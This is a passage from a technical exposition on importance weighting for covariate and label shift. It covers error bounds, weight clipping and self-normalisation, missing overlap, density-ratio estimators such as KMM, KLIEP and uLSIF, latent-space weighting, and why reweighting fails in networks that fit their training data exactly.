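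Cortes and colleagues proved a second bound for such cases, which requires only a finite d₂ and a model class of limited complexity, measured by its pseudo-dimension p. Apart from logarithmic factors, the margin is of order √d₂ × (p/n)^(3/8), which shrinks a little more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2), though they note that a less readable version of the bound shrinks faster. Ma and colleagues get a better rate for kernel regression with D dimensions when the true function belongs to the model class. Their error is of order d₂D/n, whereas the results of Cortes and colleagues give the square root of that.

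There is also a lower bound. If the model class includes a model that is wrong everywhere, and the variance of the weights is at least M²/n, then with some fixed probability the weighted error of at least one model is off by √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) or more. The proof uses the always-wrong model, whose weighted error is the average weight. This shows that the dependence on d₂ is real, but the fixed probability is well under 1%, and the result concerns estimates of error, so it does not show that the learner will choose a bad model.

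### When a few examples decide the fit

In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, weighting succeeded or failed depending on the spread of the training data. The test inputs came in equal parts from two round normal clusters in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The training clusters were centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Labels were positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside, and the learner had to choose a line tangent to that circle. The best line for the training data runs roughly vertically between the training clusters, while the best line for the test data runs horizontally. Because no line can reproduce a circle, the model was misspecified, and the learner needed the weights to find the best line for the test data.

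When the training clusters had 0.75 times the spread of the test clusters, the weighted learner's error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When they had 0.3 times the spread, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples and varied a lot over the 40 runs. When both distributions are normal, the mean squared weight is finite only if the training spread is more than 1/√2 (about 0.71) times the test spread. The ratio of 0.75 is just above this limit, and 0.3 is far below it.

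A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows what goes wrong. Training and test inputs are both centred on 0, but the training standard deviation is 1 and the test standard deviation is 10. The training data cover the middle of the test distribution well, but about three quarters of the test population lies farther out than the most extreme of 1,000 typical training examples. The outermost training examples must represent that whole region. An example at 0 has weight 0.1, one at 3.3 has weight 22, and one at 4 has weight 275, about as much as the other 999 examples together. If the example at 4 has an unusual label, the model will fit that label.

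More data helps very slowly because the outermost example lies farther out in a larger sample, which increases its weight. Cortes and colleagues calculate that this weight grows roughly as n^0.99, almost as fast as the sample size n.

### Clipping and self-normalised weights

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit θ with θ. This caps the influence of any one example, but it also removes part of the test population from the average. The expected estimate falls by

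E_train( max(w(x) − θ, 0) L ),

so clipping always makes a model look better than it is, unless the model makes no mistakes where the weights are large. The table shows the effect for a model that is always wrong, with 1,000 training examples and a shift of m = 2.

| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate of the error rate | Standard deviation (points) | Root mean square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
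| No limit | 100% | 23 | 23 |
| 234 | 98% | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 91% | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 72% | 5 | 29 |

Clipping the weights helps here when it is moderate but hurts when it is severe. The best limit depends on the model's losses where the weights are large, and the learner has few examples there.

Cortes and colleagues warn against clipping weights routinely. In their two-cluster experiment with the ratio of 0.75, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating the density ratio. Liu and colleagues, who do have to estimate the density ratio, build a limit into their method.

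Ma and colleagues showed that clipped weights are nearly optimal for kernel regression, which is consistent with this warning because their limit is much higher. It is √(n d₂), the 234 in the table, and fewer than one sample in ten contains a weight that large. In the same example, clipping the top 1% of weights would set the limit at about 14 and remove 23% of the test population from the average. Their limit also rises with n, so the bias disappears as the sample grows.

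As an alternative, Cortes and colleagues sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups of equal size, and gave each example the average weight of its group. This preserves the total weight, which clipping reduces. The number of groups controls the strength of the correction, from no weighting with one group to full weighting with one group per example. They chose this number by cross-validation, and the error fell faster than with the original weights.

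Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n. A model that is always wrong then gets an estimated error of exactly 100%, and the learner needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. The estimate is slightly biased because its denominator is random. With a single example, the weight cancels and leaves the ordinary training loss, so in very small samples the estimate leans towards the training risk. Agapiou and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and 1, the bias is at most 12d₂/n and the mean squared error at most 4d₂/n. The bias therefore shrinks faster than the random error, which falls as 1/√n. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), self-normalised estimates can have a smaller variance than a plain average over a sample from the test distribution.

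Self-normalisation does not fix extreme weights. Suppose the test inputs are centred on 5 and the training inputs on 0, both with variance 1. In a typical sample of 1,000, the average weight is about 0.06, so the unnormalised estimates of a model's error rate and accuracy sum to 6%. After normalisation they sum to 100%, but a single example supplies about half of the total weight. Self-normalisation also does not change which model has the lowest weighted loss, because it divides every model's loss by the same number.

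### When training inputs never reach part of the test population

Weights become large where the training data are sparse relative to the test data, and where there are no training data, there are no examples to weight. Suppose a share q of test inputs falls in a region A that the training distribution never reaches. For any rule that assigns inputs to two classes, a second rule can match it outside A and give the opposite label everywhere inside A. Both rules produce the same training data, so the learner fits the same model whichever is true, however it weights the examples. Each of the model's predictions inside A is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its error rates there under the two rules add up to 100%. Under at least one of the rules, errors inside A therefore add q/2 or more to the test error.

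This argument applies to every learning method that uses only the training data, and collecting more data from the same distribution does not help. Missing overlap is also a problem for the assumption that the labelling rule is unchanged. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the training version of P(y|x) is arbitrary wherever training inputs never occur. The size of a change in the rule is therefore not well defined there, and training data cannot show whether the rule has changed.

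The effective sample size does not reveal such a gap. In the earlier training sample with no old people, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 examples is still 1,000. The only sign of the gap is that the weights average 0.2 instead of 1, and self-normalisation removes that sign.

Restricting the possible rules does not always help. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example in which the true boundary is a straight line through the origin. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs also include another pair, v and −v. Many lines fit the labels of u and −u, some with v on one side and some with v on the other.

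One method lets the model abstain by rejecting some inputs instead of labelling them. The model learns from labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and it rejects test inputs that it can reliably tell apart from training inputs with the same predicted label. For some classes of noise-free rules, it wrongly labels at most a small share ε of test inputs and rejects at most a share ε of training inputs. It rejects at most a share of test inputs equal to ε plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of inputs under the two distributions. If the distributions hardly overlap, the model may reject nearly every test input.

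A related result concerns representations, the recodings of inputs that a model learns before it predicts. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) compare, in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, a representation learned from one training distribution with a constant one, which discards all information about the input. They prove that for every test distribution outside the training data on which the learned representation does better than the constant one, there are many on which it does worse.

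### What can justify extrapolation

Real labelling rules are rarely as arbitrary as the swapped labels in A. If the learner knows the form of the relation, data from one region can determine it everywhere. Suppose 100 examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true relation is a straight line, and the noise has variance 1. A line fitted without importance weights gives predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = 0.5 and 0.87 at x = 3. The prediction at x = 3 is still unbiased, and more data would make it more precise.

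The weakness of the reply is that a wrong form may be impossible to detect from the training data. If the true relation is y = x + 0.1x², the best straight line on the training inputs is off by at most 0.02 there. With this much noise, 100 examples are too few to detect such a small curve. At x = 3 the same line is off by 0.62, and more data between 0 and 1 would not reduce that error unless the learner also changed the model.

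Smoothness is a weaker assumption. If the probability of a label changes by at most C × r^α between inputs a distance r apart, training examples carry some information about nearby inputs, and less about distant ones. What matters is then how many training examples lie close to a typical test input. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a transfer exponent γ. It is the smallest number for which some constant c > 0 satisfies

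P_train(ball of radius r around x) ≥ c × r^γ × P_test(ball of radius r around x)

for essentially all test inputs x and all radii r, with distances scaled so that the input space has diameter 1. If the weights are bounded, γ = 0. If test inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the training density is proportional to |x|, training examples thin out near 0 and γ = 1. If the test distribution covers a region that the training distribution never reaches, γ is infinite.

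The exponent γ determines how many labels from the test distribution would be as useful as n training labels. With one input, test inputs spread fairly evenly, and α = 1, that number is n^(3/(3+γ)), ignoring constant factors. For 10,000 training labels, this gives 10,000 test labels at γ = 0, 1,000 at γ = 1 and 100 at γ = 3. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can do better in the worst case, even if it knows both input distributions exactly. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier reaches this rate without importance weights.

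The transfer exponent can be finite when the mean squared weight is infinite, and vice versa. In the example with γ = 1, the mean squared weight is infinite, yet the nearest-neighbour classifier still learns. The exponent can even be finite when importance weights do not exist, for example when training inputs fill a cube and test inputs lie on a flat slice through it. Ma and colleagues give an example of the reverse using two normal distributions with the same mean but different spreads. The mean squared weight can be finite while the exponent is infinite, because the exponent's condition must hold even far out in the tails.

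Assuming smoothness justifies predictions where training data are sparse and slightly beyond the region they cover, but not far outside it. To allow for training and test distributions that only partly overlap, Kpotufe and Martinet add a term to their error bound that does not shrink as training data accumulate.

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested extrapolation on real data. They trained 12 methods on seven engineering data sets to produce intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. In five of the data sets, the hardest test had no overlap with the training data along one input. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete. In the other two, the relation between inputs and outcome changed instead. For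 the 11 methods that always gave an interval, their intervals contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average across all seven data sets.

Beyond the training range, each kind of model extrapolated according to its built-in assumptions. Tree-based models predicted a constant, and neural networks with ReLU activations continued in straight lines. Gaussian processes returned towards their prior, and their intervals widened, sometimes to twice the full range of the outcome.

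The twelfth method set its intervals by importance-weighting the errors on held-out training examples, and it could abstain when the weighted examples did not support a finite interval. On the five data sets without overlap, it abstained 98% of the time. Lawal and colleagues traced these abstentions to small effective sample sizes. Where they knew the true weights, the method abstained just as often with them as with estimated weights. It gave intervals for a few of the older concrete samples, but only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

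## Estimating the weights from data

Most of the calculations so far took the density ratio as known. In practice the learner has only a sample of training inputs and a sample of test inputs, and must estimate w(x) from them. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the resulting error into two parts. One is the random error of a weighted average, which shrinks as labelled examples accumulate. The other is a bias,

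E_train( (w(x) − ŵ(x)) L ),

where ŵ(x) is the estimated weight and L the loss. More labelled examples do not reduce this bias. If losses lie between 0 and 1, it is at most the average absolute error of the weights.

Suppose the learner estimates the weights of the young and the old as 0.4 and 3.4, when the true weights are 0.25 and 4. The estimates look plausible because they still average 1 over the training population. With these estimates, the model that errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old has a weighted error of 23.6%, although its test error is 26%.

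### Dividing two density estimates

The obvious approach is to estimate the test and training input densities separately and divide the first by the second. A kernel density estimator estimates each density by placing a small bump on every sample point and averaging the bumps. Huang, Smola and colleagues warn in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in the training density can produce very large weights. For example, if the true densities at some input are 0.02 at test time and 0.01 in training, the correct weight is 2, but estimating the training density as 0.002 raises it to 10.

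Density estimation also gets much harder as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and the estimate at a point uses the examples in a smaller cube around it that spans half the range of each input. The smaller cube holds half the sample when there is one input, but only about one example in a thousand when there are ten.

The ratio of test to training density can be simple even when the densities themselves are hard to estimate. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues drew 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution and 1,000 test inputs from the same distribution with the first coordinate shifted by 1. The true weight is exp(x₁ − 1/2), regardless of the number of coordinates. As that number increased from 1 to 20, the error from dividing two density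 estimates rose sharply. Methods that estimate the ratio directly tended to have smaller errors when their settings were suitable.

### A classifier that separates training from test inputs

A direct method that needs only standard software is to pool the two samples, mark each input as "training" or "test", and train a classifier to predict the mark. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derive the weights from its predictions using Bayes' rule. In a pool of n_train training inputs and n_test test inputs, the odds that an input at x came from the test sample are

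P(test|x) / P(train|x) = n_test p_test(x) / ( n_train p_train(x) ).

Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (n_train / n_test) × P(test|x) / P(train|x).

Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and 500 test inputs, and the classifier predicts a probability of 0.5 that an input at some x is a test input. The odds are 1, and multiplying by 1,000/500 to correct for the sample sizes gives a weight of 2. Test inputs are as common as training inputs near x even though the test sample is half as large, so the test density there must be twice the training density. The weight is 1 where the predicted probability is 1/3, the share of test inputs in the pooled data.

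The method requires accurate probabilities, not just accurate classification. Logistic regression, for example, assumes that the logarithm of the weight is linear in the features. This assumption holds exactly for two normal distributions with the same variance. If the means are 0 and m and the variance is 1, then log w(x) = mx − m²/2. If the variances differ, the classifier also needs x² as a feature. Practitioners can choose the classifier's settings by ordinary cross-validation, because the marks are known for every input in the pool.

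Bickel and colleagues argue that estimating the weights first and the model afterwards does not generally find the best combination of the two. They instead jointly minimise the weighted training loss, the loss of the training-versus-test classifier and two penalties, and they tested this method on spam filtering, text classification and landmine detection. The risk is that shrinking the weights of hard examples also lowers the weighted training loss, and only the classifier's own loss and the penalties counteract this.

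### Why a near-perfect classifier is bad news

If a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs almost perfectly, the two distributions hardly overlap. Most training examples then have weights near zero, and a few have very large ones. The table shows this for normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by m, with equal numbers of training and test inputs.

| Shift m | Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 1,000 training examples count as |
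|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 779 |
| 1 | 69% | 368 |
| 2 | 84% | 18 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.12 |

When the predicted test probability is high, small errors in it also change the weight a lot. With 1,000 training and 500 test inputs, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 198, and 0.999 gives 1,998. The classifier's log loss on a test input differs by less than 0.01 between these two predictions, so training only weakly favors one over the other.

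A classifier can also be near-perfect on the data it was trained on because it has overfitted. Logistic regression with more features than pooled inputs can usually separate the two samples completely, even if both come from the same distribution and every true weight is 1. Without a penalty on the coefficients, fitting pushes the predicted probability that each training input came from the test sample towards 0, so all the weights approach 0 too. Adding a penalty reduces the problem, as does predicting each input with a classifier trained on the others.

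### Kernel mean matching

Huang and colleagues' method, kernel mean matching (KMM), does not fit a function for the ratio. It assigns a number βᵢ to each training input so that the weighted training inputs resemble the test inputs on average. If Φ(x) is a list of features of x, the method minimises

‖ (1/n_train) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_test) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²,

where xᵢ are the training inputs and x′ⱼ the test inputs. Each βᵢ must lie between 0 and a cap B, and their average must be within ε of 1.

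With Φ(x) = (x, x²), the weights would match only the mean and the mean square of the test inputs. A kernel corresponds to a much longer list of features, which is infinite for a Gaussian kernel. Huang and colleagues prove that if the learner knew both distributions exactly, matching the averages under such a kernel would recover the density ratio, as long as the distributions overlap. In finite samples, the averages differ even under the true weights, by an amount of order √(B²/n_train + 1/n_test) if the ratio never exceeds B. The input dimension does not appear in this bound, but convergence is slow when the ratio can be large. The bound also covers only the averages, so it does not guarantee that the individual weights are close to the true ones.

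In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set B = 1,000 and ε = 1 − 1/√n_train. With 100 training examples, the average weight can then be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9. The tolerance ε grows with the sample size, although their analysis suggests that it should shrink as 1/√n_train. The kernel width is harder to choose. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that the method gives weights only at the training inputs, so different widths can't be scored on held-out data. Importance-weighted cross-validation of the final model can't be used to choose the width either, since it needs the weights first.

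Huang and colleagues compared their method, kernel mean matching, with no weighting and with weights computed from the true selection probabilities. They ran 23 experiments on benchmark data with deliberately biased training samples. Kernel mean matching had a lower average error than no weighting in all 23, and the lowest of the three in 13. Some of the gains were tiny, and in six of the twelve regression problems the corrected model still did worse than always predicting the mean label. In several experiments the selection depended on the labels, so the covariate shift assumption did not hold.

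Estimated weights can work better than the true ones because they adapt to the sample. Suppose 850 of 1,000 training examples happen to be young, when the expected number is 800. With the true weights of 0.25 for the young and 4 for the old, old examples make up 74% of the weighted sample. Matching the averages gives weights of about 0.24 and 5.3, which bring the old share to exactly 80%, as in the test population.

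### KLIEP and least-squares fitting

Sugiyama and colleagues proposed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), which fits a function and can therefore score it on held-out inputs. The function is a sum of Gaussian bumps K with non-negative coefficients:

ŵ(x) = α₁K(x, c₁) + … + α_bK(x, c_b).

The centres are up to 100 randomly chosen test inputs, because the ratio tends to be large, and to need the most detail, where test inputs are common. Multiplying ŵ(x) by the training density gives an estimate of the test density, and KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true test density to this estimate. Only one term of the divergence depends on ŵ, so the problem becomes

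maximise (1/n_test) Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ), subject to (1/n_train) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1.

Without the constraint, the learner could increase the objective without limit by multiplying ŵ by a constant. Any local optimum of the problem is also a global optimum. To choose the width of the bumps, the learner holds out some test inputs and picks the width with the highest average log ŵ on them. Test inputs need no labels and are often plentiful, so holding some out usually leaves enough to fit the weights. The method assumes that a sum of bumps can approximate the ratio well. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) added proofs of convergence in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*.

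Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) uses the same kind of function but minimises its squared error, ½ E_train( (ŵ(x) − w(x))² ). This looks impossible without knowing w. Expanding the square, however, leaves w in only two places. One is a constant that does not affect the fit, and the other is E_train( w(x) ŵ(x) ), which equals E_test( ŵ(x) ) by the importance-weighting identity. The learner can therefore minimise

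½ E_train( ŵ(x)² ) − E_test( ŵ(x) ),

estimating each average from its own sample. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, add a penalty and solve this with non-negative coefficients. Their faster version, unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF), drops the sign restriction and uses a squared penalty of strength λ. The solution is then

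α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

with any negative coefficients set to zero. H holds the average products of pairs of bumps over the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and h holds the average height of each bump over the test inputs. A similar formula gives the leave-one-out cross-validation score without refitting, which makes it cheap to choose the bump width and λ. In both versions, the expected objective approaches that of the best fit the penalised model allows at a rate of 1/n_train, if the number of test inputs grows faster than n_train². This does not guarantee convergence to the true ratio when the bumps can't represent it.

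With two groups, as in the example of the young and the old, both objectives give weights of 0.25 and 4, since there are only two numbers to fit. When the model can't match the ratio, the logarithm in KLIEP heavily penalises a weight near zero at a test input, while the squared error in LSIF penalises large misses at training inputs. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori later placed both estimators in one framework based on Bregman divergences, a family of discrepancy measures.

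Kanamori and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmark data sets with 100 training and 500 test examples each. They trained a kernel model with each set of weights and measured its test error relative to that of the same model trained without weights.

| Method | How its settings were chosen | Average test error (no weighting = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Two density estimates | Cross-validation of each density | 1.07 |
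| Kernel logistic regression | Cross-validation of the classifier | 1.07 |
| Kernel mean matching | Median distance between inputs as the width | 1.17 |
| KLIEP | Cross-validation on test inputs | 0.95 |
| uLSIF | Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.96 |

Three of the five methods did worse on average than no weighting. The poor result for kernel mean matching reflects its kernel width, since Sugiyama and colleagues got averages between 0.98 and 1.20 with three fixed widths on the same data sets. The main advantage of uLSIF was speed. KLIEP took 3.6 times as long as uLSIF on these data, and logistic regression took 5 to 10 times as long, including tuning, in a separate simulation.

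The shift in these benchmarks was also mild. Sugiyama and colleagues scaled each input to lie between 0 and 1, picked one input, x, and accepted examples into the test set with probability min(1, 4x²). If x is uniformly distributed, the largest true weight is only 1.5, and 100 weighted training examples count as about 74 unweighted ones. Even perfect weights would therefore have helped little, and errors in the estimated weights could easily exceed the benefit.

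### Relative ratios and unbounded weights

One remedy for extreme weights is to compare the test density with a mixture of both densities. The relative density ratio is

φ(x) = p_test(x) / ( (1 − a) p_train(x) + a p_test(x) ) = w(x) / ( a w(x) + 1 − a ),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1/a, however large w(x) becomes. With a = 0.5, the weights 0.25 and 4 become 0.4 and 1.6, and a weight of 8,100 becomes just under 2. Using these values directly as importance weights gives a partial correction. For the young and the old, it is the same compromise as raising the weights to the power 0.5.

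Liu and colleagues use the relative ratio only as an intermediate step. They estimate φ with a kernel method, cut off values close to 1/a, and convert the result back:

w(x) = (1 − a) φ(x) / ( 1 − a φ(x) ).

The cut-off is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. With a = 0.5, an estimate of 1.98 converts to a weight of 99 and an estimate of 1.99 to a weight of 199.

Their convergence theorem allows the ratio to be unbounded, but it makes several other assumptions. The inputs must lie in a compact set (for numerical inputs, a closed and bounded region), which excludes normal distributions. The relative ratio must belong to the kernel's function space, with a smoothness ι of at least 1/2. Finally, the average of w(x)^k over the training distribution must be finite for some k above 2. With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the error in φ shrinks as n^(−ι/(2ι+1)), the best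 possible rate. The bound on the error in w shrinks more slowly, as n^(−r) with

r = (1 − 4/k) × ι/(2ι + 1).

This exponent is zero at k = 4, so the theorem guarantees convergence only if some moment above the fourth is finite. When ι = 1, the exponent is 1/6 for k = 8 and approaches 1/3 if all moments are finite. Halving the error then takes 64 times as many inputs in the first case and about 8 times as many in the second. In the paper's example, the training inputs are uniform and the test density is −log(x), so the density ratio has finite moments of every order.

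Liu and colleagues also show how many unlabelled inputs are enough for the estimated weights to work nearly as well as the true ones in kernel regression. If all moments are finite and there are n labelled examples, n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution are enough, ignoring constants. For 1,000 labelled examples, that is about 32,000 when ι = 1 and a million when ι = 1/2. The result covers only well-specified models, which need weights least, and Liu and colleagues leave misspecified models as an open question. Other recent theories make different assumptions. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Zheng and colleagues that estimates the logarithm of the ratio and requires the ratio to stay above some positive number.

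### Chains of intermediate distributions

When training and test inputs are too far apart for one classifier to estimate the ratio, the learner can put intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_k between them and multiply the ratios of neighbours:

w(x) = ( p₁(x) / p_train(x) ) × ( p₂(x) / p₁(x) ) × … × ( p_test(x) / p_k(x) ).

Enabe and Provasi mention this technique, telescoping ratio estimation, as a way to handle distributions with a large Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 4, the best classifier is right 98% of the time, so few inputs show how the odds change from one to the other. With intermediate distributions at means 1, 2 and 3, each classifier compares two distributions whose means differ by 1, and can be right only 69% of the time. The logarithms of the four ratios are x − 0.5, x − 1.5, x − 2.5 and x − 3.5, which add up to 4x − 8, the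 correct log ratio for the original two distributions.

The errors multiply too. If each of the four ratios is 20% too high, the weight is about twice what it should be. Chaining the ratios also doesn't make the true weights any more equal, so with a shift of 4, 1,000 examples still have an effective sample size of about 0.0001, however accurately the learner estimates the ratio.

Enabe and Provasi's own method addresses both the accuracy of the ratio and the spread of the weights. They train a neural network to output the ratio, constraining the weights to average 1 over the training inputs. An optional constraint makes the weighted training averages of chosen features equal their test averages. A penalty on the mean squared weight limits the loss of effective sample size but adds some bias. In their experiments, the method had lower test error than no weighting and older ratio estimators.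 One of their error guarantees held less often than it should have, and how often it held was correlated with how much the class frequencies had changed between training and test. Such a change can violate the covariate shift assumption, and no estimate of the input ratio can correct for that.

### Weighting in a learned feature space

Many of the inputs that shift may be unrelated to the label. Including these inputs in the weights makes the ratio harder to estimate and the weights more uneven, with no benefit. In the earlier example of 20 independent inputs that each shift by 0.5, 1,000 examples count as 7. If only one of those inputs affects the label, the learner can weight by that input alone, and the same examples count as 779.

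Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, build a method for classification on this idea. It has three stages, and their theory uses separate data for each:

1. A network learns a short list of features R(x) from labelled training examples. Its objective rewards statistical dependence between the features and the label, and a penalty pulls the distribution of the features towards a standard normal.
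2. A classifier learns to separate training from test inputs using only R(x), and its odds give the weights.
3. A predictor that takes R(x) as its input minimises the weighted training loss.

The main condition is that once the features R(x) are known, the rest of x does not help to predict y. The distribution of y given R(x) is then the same in training and at test time. The weight in feature space is the average of the original weights over all training inputs with the same features, so variation in the weights that is unrelated to the label averages out.

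If the condition holds exactly and the density ratio is bounded above and away from zero, the difficulty of estimating the weights depends on the number of features d rather than the number of input variables p. When the training-versus-test classifier is trained on m examples, the bound on this part of the error changes from m^(−β/(2β+p)) to m^(−β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where β measures the smoothness of the log ratio. For example, if p = 20, d = 2 and β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many examples in the original space and 8 times as many in feature space.

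These rates assume that the first stage has succeeded. When Jiao and colleagues include the error from learning the features in a more general theorem, the exponent again depends on p. They avoid this in a special case where the network only has to identify the one relevant input. The chance of picking the wrong input falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples.

If the features lose information about the label, the bound includes two more errors. The best predictor based on the features may be worse than the best predictor based on all the inputs. The labelling rule given the features may also differ between training and test, so that a covariate shift in the inputs becomes a concept shift in the features.

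The rehabilitation centre from the first section illustrates both errors. Suppose the inputs are obesity and smoking, and the learned features keep only obesity. Among obese people, the rate of heart disease is 20.3% in training and 25.0% at the centre. Weights based on obesity alone are the same for all obese people, so the estimate stays at 20.3%. Weights based on both inputs are 0.22 for non-smokers and 8 for smokers, and they raise the estimate for obese people to the correct 25.0%. A predictor that uses only obesity can therefore benefit from weights computed on all the inputs, even though it cannot tell smokers from non-smokers.

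Jiao and colleagues compared their method on six data sets with three variants: the same features without weights, the same features with weights from the original inputs, and no learned features. Their method was the most accurate on all six. On simulated two-moons data, its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 84.8% for unweighted features and 81.6% for features with weights from the original inputs. The gain over unweighted features was much smaller on some real data. On Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, accuracy was 68.9% with their method and 66.7% with unweighted features.

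Latent-space weighting beat ordinary training and nine adaptation methods when networks were trained from scratch on three Office-Caltech sources and tested on the fourth, whichever source was held out. But with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it came last on three of the four sources. On Amazon product photographs, for example, it reached 85.9%, while ordinary training reached 95.8%. Jiao and colleagues note that these photographs may not satisfy covariate shift. Their experiments also used tempered weights, which the convergence theorems do not cover.

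### Weights under label shift

Under label shift the inputs within each class stay the same, so the ratio depends on the class alone:

v(y) = P_test(y) / P_train(y).

With two classes the learner has only two numbers to estimate, but the test labels that would give P_test(y) directly are missing. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, derive an identity that makes up for this. If the learner multiplies a kernel function of the training inputs by the class weights v(y) and averages, the result equals the plain average of that function over the test inputs. The same argument works for any function of the input, including the prediction of a classifier. For every predicted class i, it gives the equation

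P_test(predict i) = Σⱼ P_train(predict i, true class j) × v(j).

The probabilities on the right form the classifier's confusion matrix, which the learner can estimate from held-out training examples. The learner can estimate the left side using only the classifier's predictions on unlabelled test inputs.

Suppose half of the training emails are spam, and a filter flags 90% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail. Flagged spam then makes up 45% of the training emails, flagged legitimate mail 10%, unflagged spam 5% and unflagged legitimate mail 40%. If the filter flags 34% of the new emails, the equations are

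0.45 v(spam) + 0.10 v(legitimate) = 0.34

0.05 v(spam) + 0.40 v(legitimate) = 0.66.

The solution is v(spam) = 0.4 and v(legitimate) = 1.6, so spam has fallen from 50% to 20% of all mail. The learner can retrain with these weights or use the new class frequencies to correct the old model's probabilities.

The filter can be inaccurate, but it must flag spam and legitimate mail at different rates. Otherwise the confusion matrix has no inverse, and the flagged share is the same however much spam there is. If the rates are close, a small sampling error in the flagged share becomes a large error in the estimated share of spam. With 500 new emails, the flagged share in the example has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which becomes 3 points in the estimate. For a filter that flags 52% of spam and 48% of legitimate mail, the same calculation gives a standard error of 56 points.

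Continuous labels lead to an extreme form of this problem. The weights v(y) are now a whole function, and they satisfy the integral equation

p_test(x) / p_train(x) = ∫ v(y) P_train(y|x) dy.

The integral averages v over all labels that are plausible for a given x, which blurs its finer details. Suppose x equals y plus normal noise with variance 1, and the label density changes by a ripple proportional to cos(3y). The resulting ripple in the input density is about 1% as high, so recovering the original requires magnifying the observed ripple about 90 times, along with the sampling noise. Finer ripples need far more magnification. The problem is therefore ill-posed, meaning that tiny errors in the input densities can produce arbitrarily large errors in v.

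Liu and Guo make the problem solvable by penalising rough solutions, on the assumption that v is a fairly smooth function in a kernel space. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, their estimate of v converges in the norm of that space at the rate n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where ι > 0 again measures smoothness. They prove this rate is the best possible under their assumptions. For ι = 1 the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With enough data to estimate the weights, kernel regression using them learns at the same optimal rate as ordinary kernel regression without a shift. With less data, the error in the weights dominates and slows learning.

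## Weighting in neural networks that fit their training data exactly

Even correct weights achieve nothing if the model does not respond to them. Take two training examples with labels 1 and 0, whose inputs both have a first feature equal to 1. A model with one parameter, f(x) = θx₁, makes the same prediction for both and cannot match both labels. Minimising the weighted squared error w₁(θ − 1)² + w₂θ² gives

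θ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂).

The prediction is 0.5 with equal weights, and 0.8 if the first example has weight 4 and the second has weight 1.

A second feature, equal to 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, with its own parameter, lets the model fit both examples exactly. The parameters (0.5, 0.5) predict 1 for the first example and 0 for the second. Both errors are zero and stay zero when multiplied by weights, so any positive weights give this same model. It predicts 0.5 for a new input halfway between the two, with features (1, 0), whichever example has the larger weight.

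Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit every training label, and practitioners often train them until they do. Unlike a misspecified linear model, such a network does not have to accept larger errors on some training examples to reduce errors on others, though it can still predict wrongly for inputs that fall between them.

### Why training ends in the same place

When there are more parameters than examples, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, so the example weights might still influence which one training finds. Suppose a third feature equals 1 in both examples. The parameters (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both fit, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If it starts from zero, it always arrives at (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

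Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give the reason. For a linear model with squared loss, each step changes the parameters by

−η Σ wᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − yᵢ ) xᵢ,

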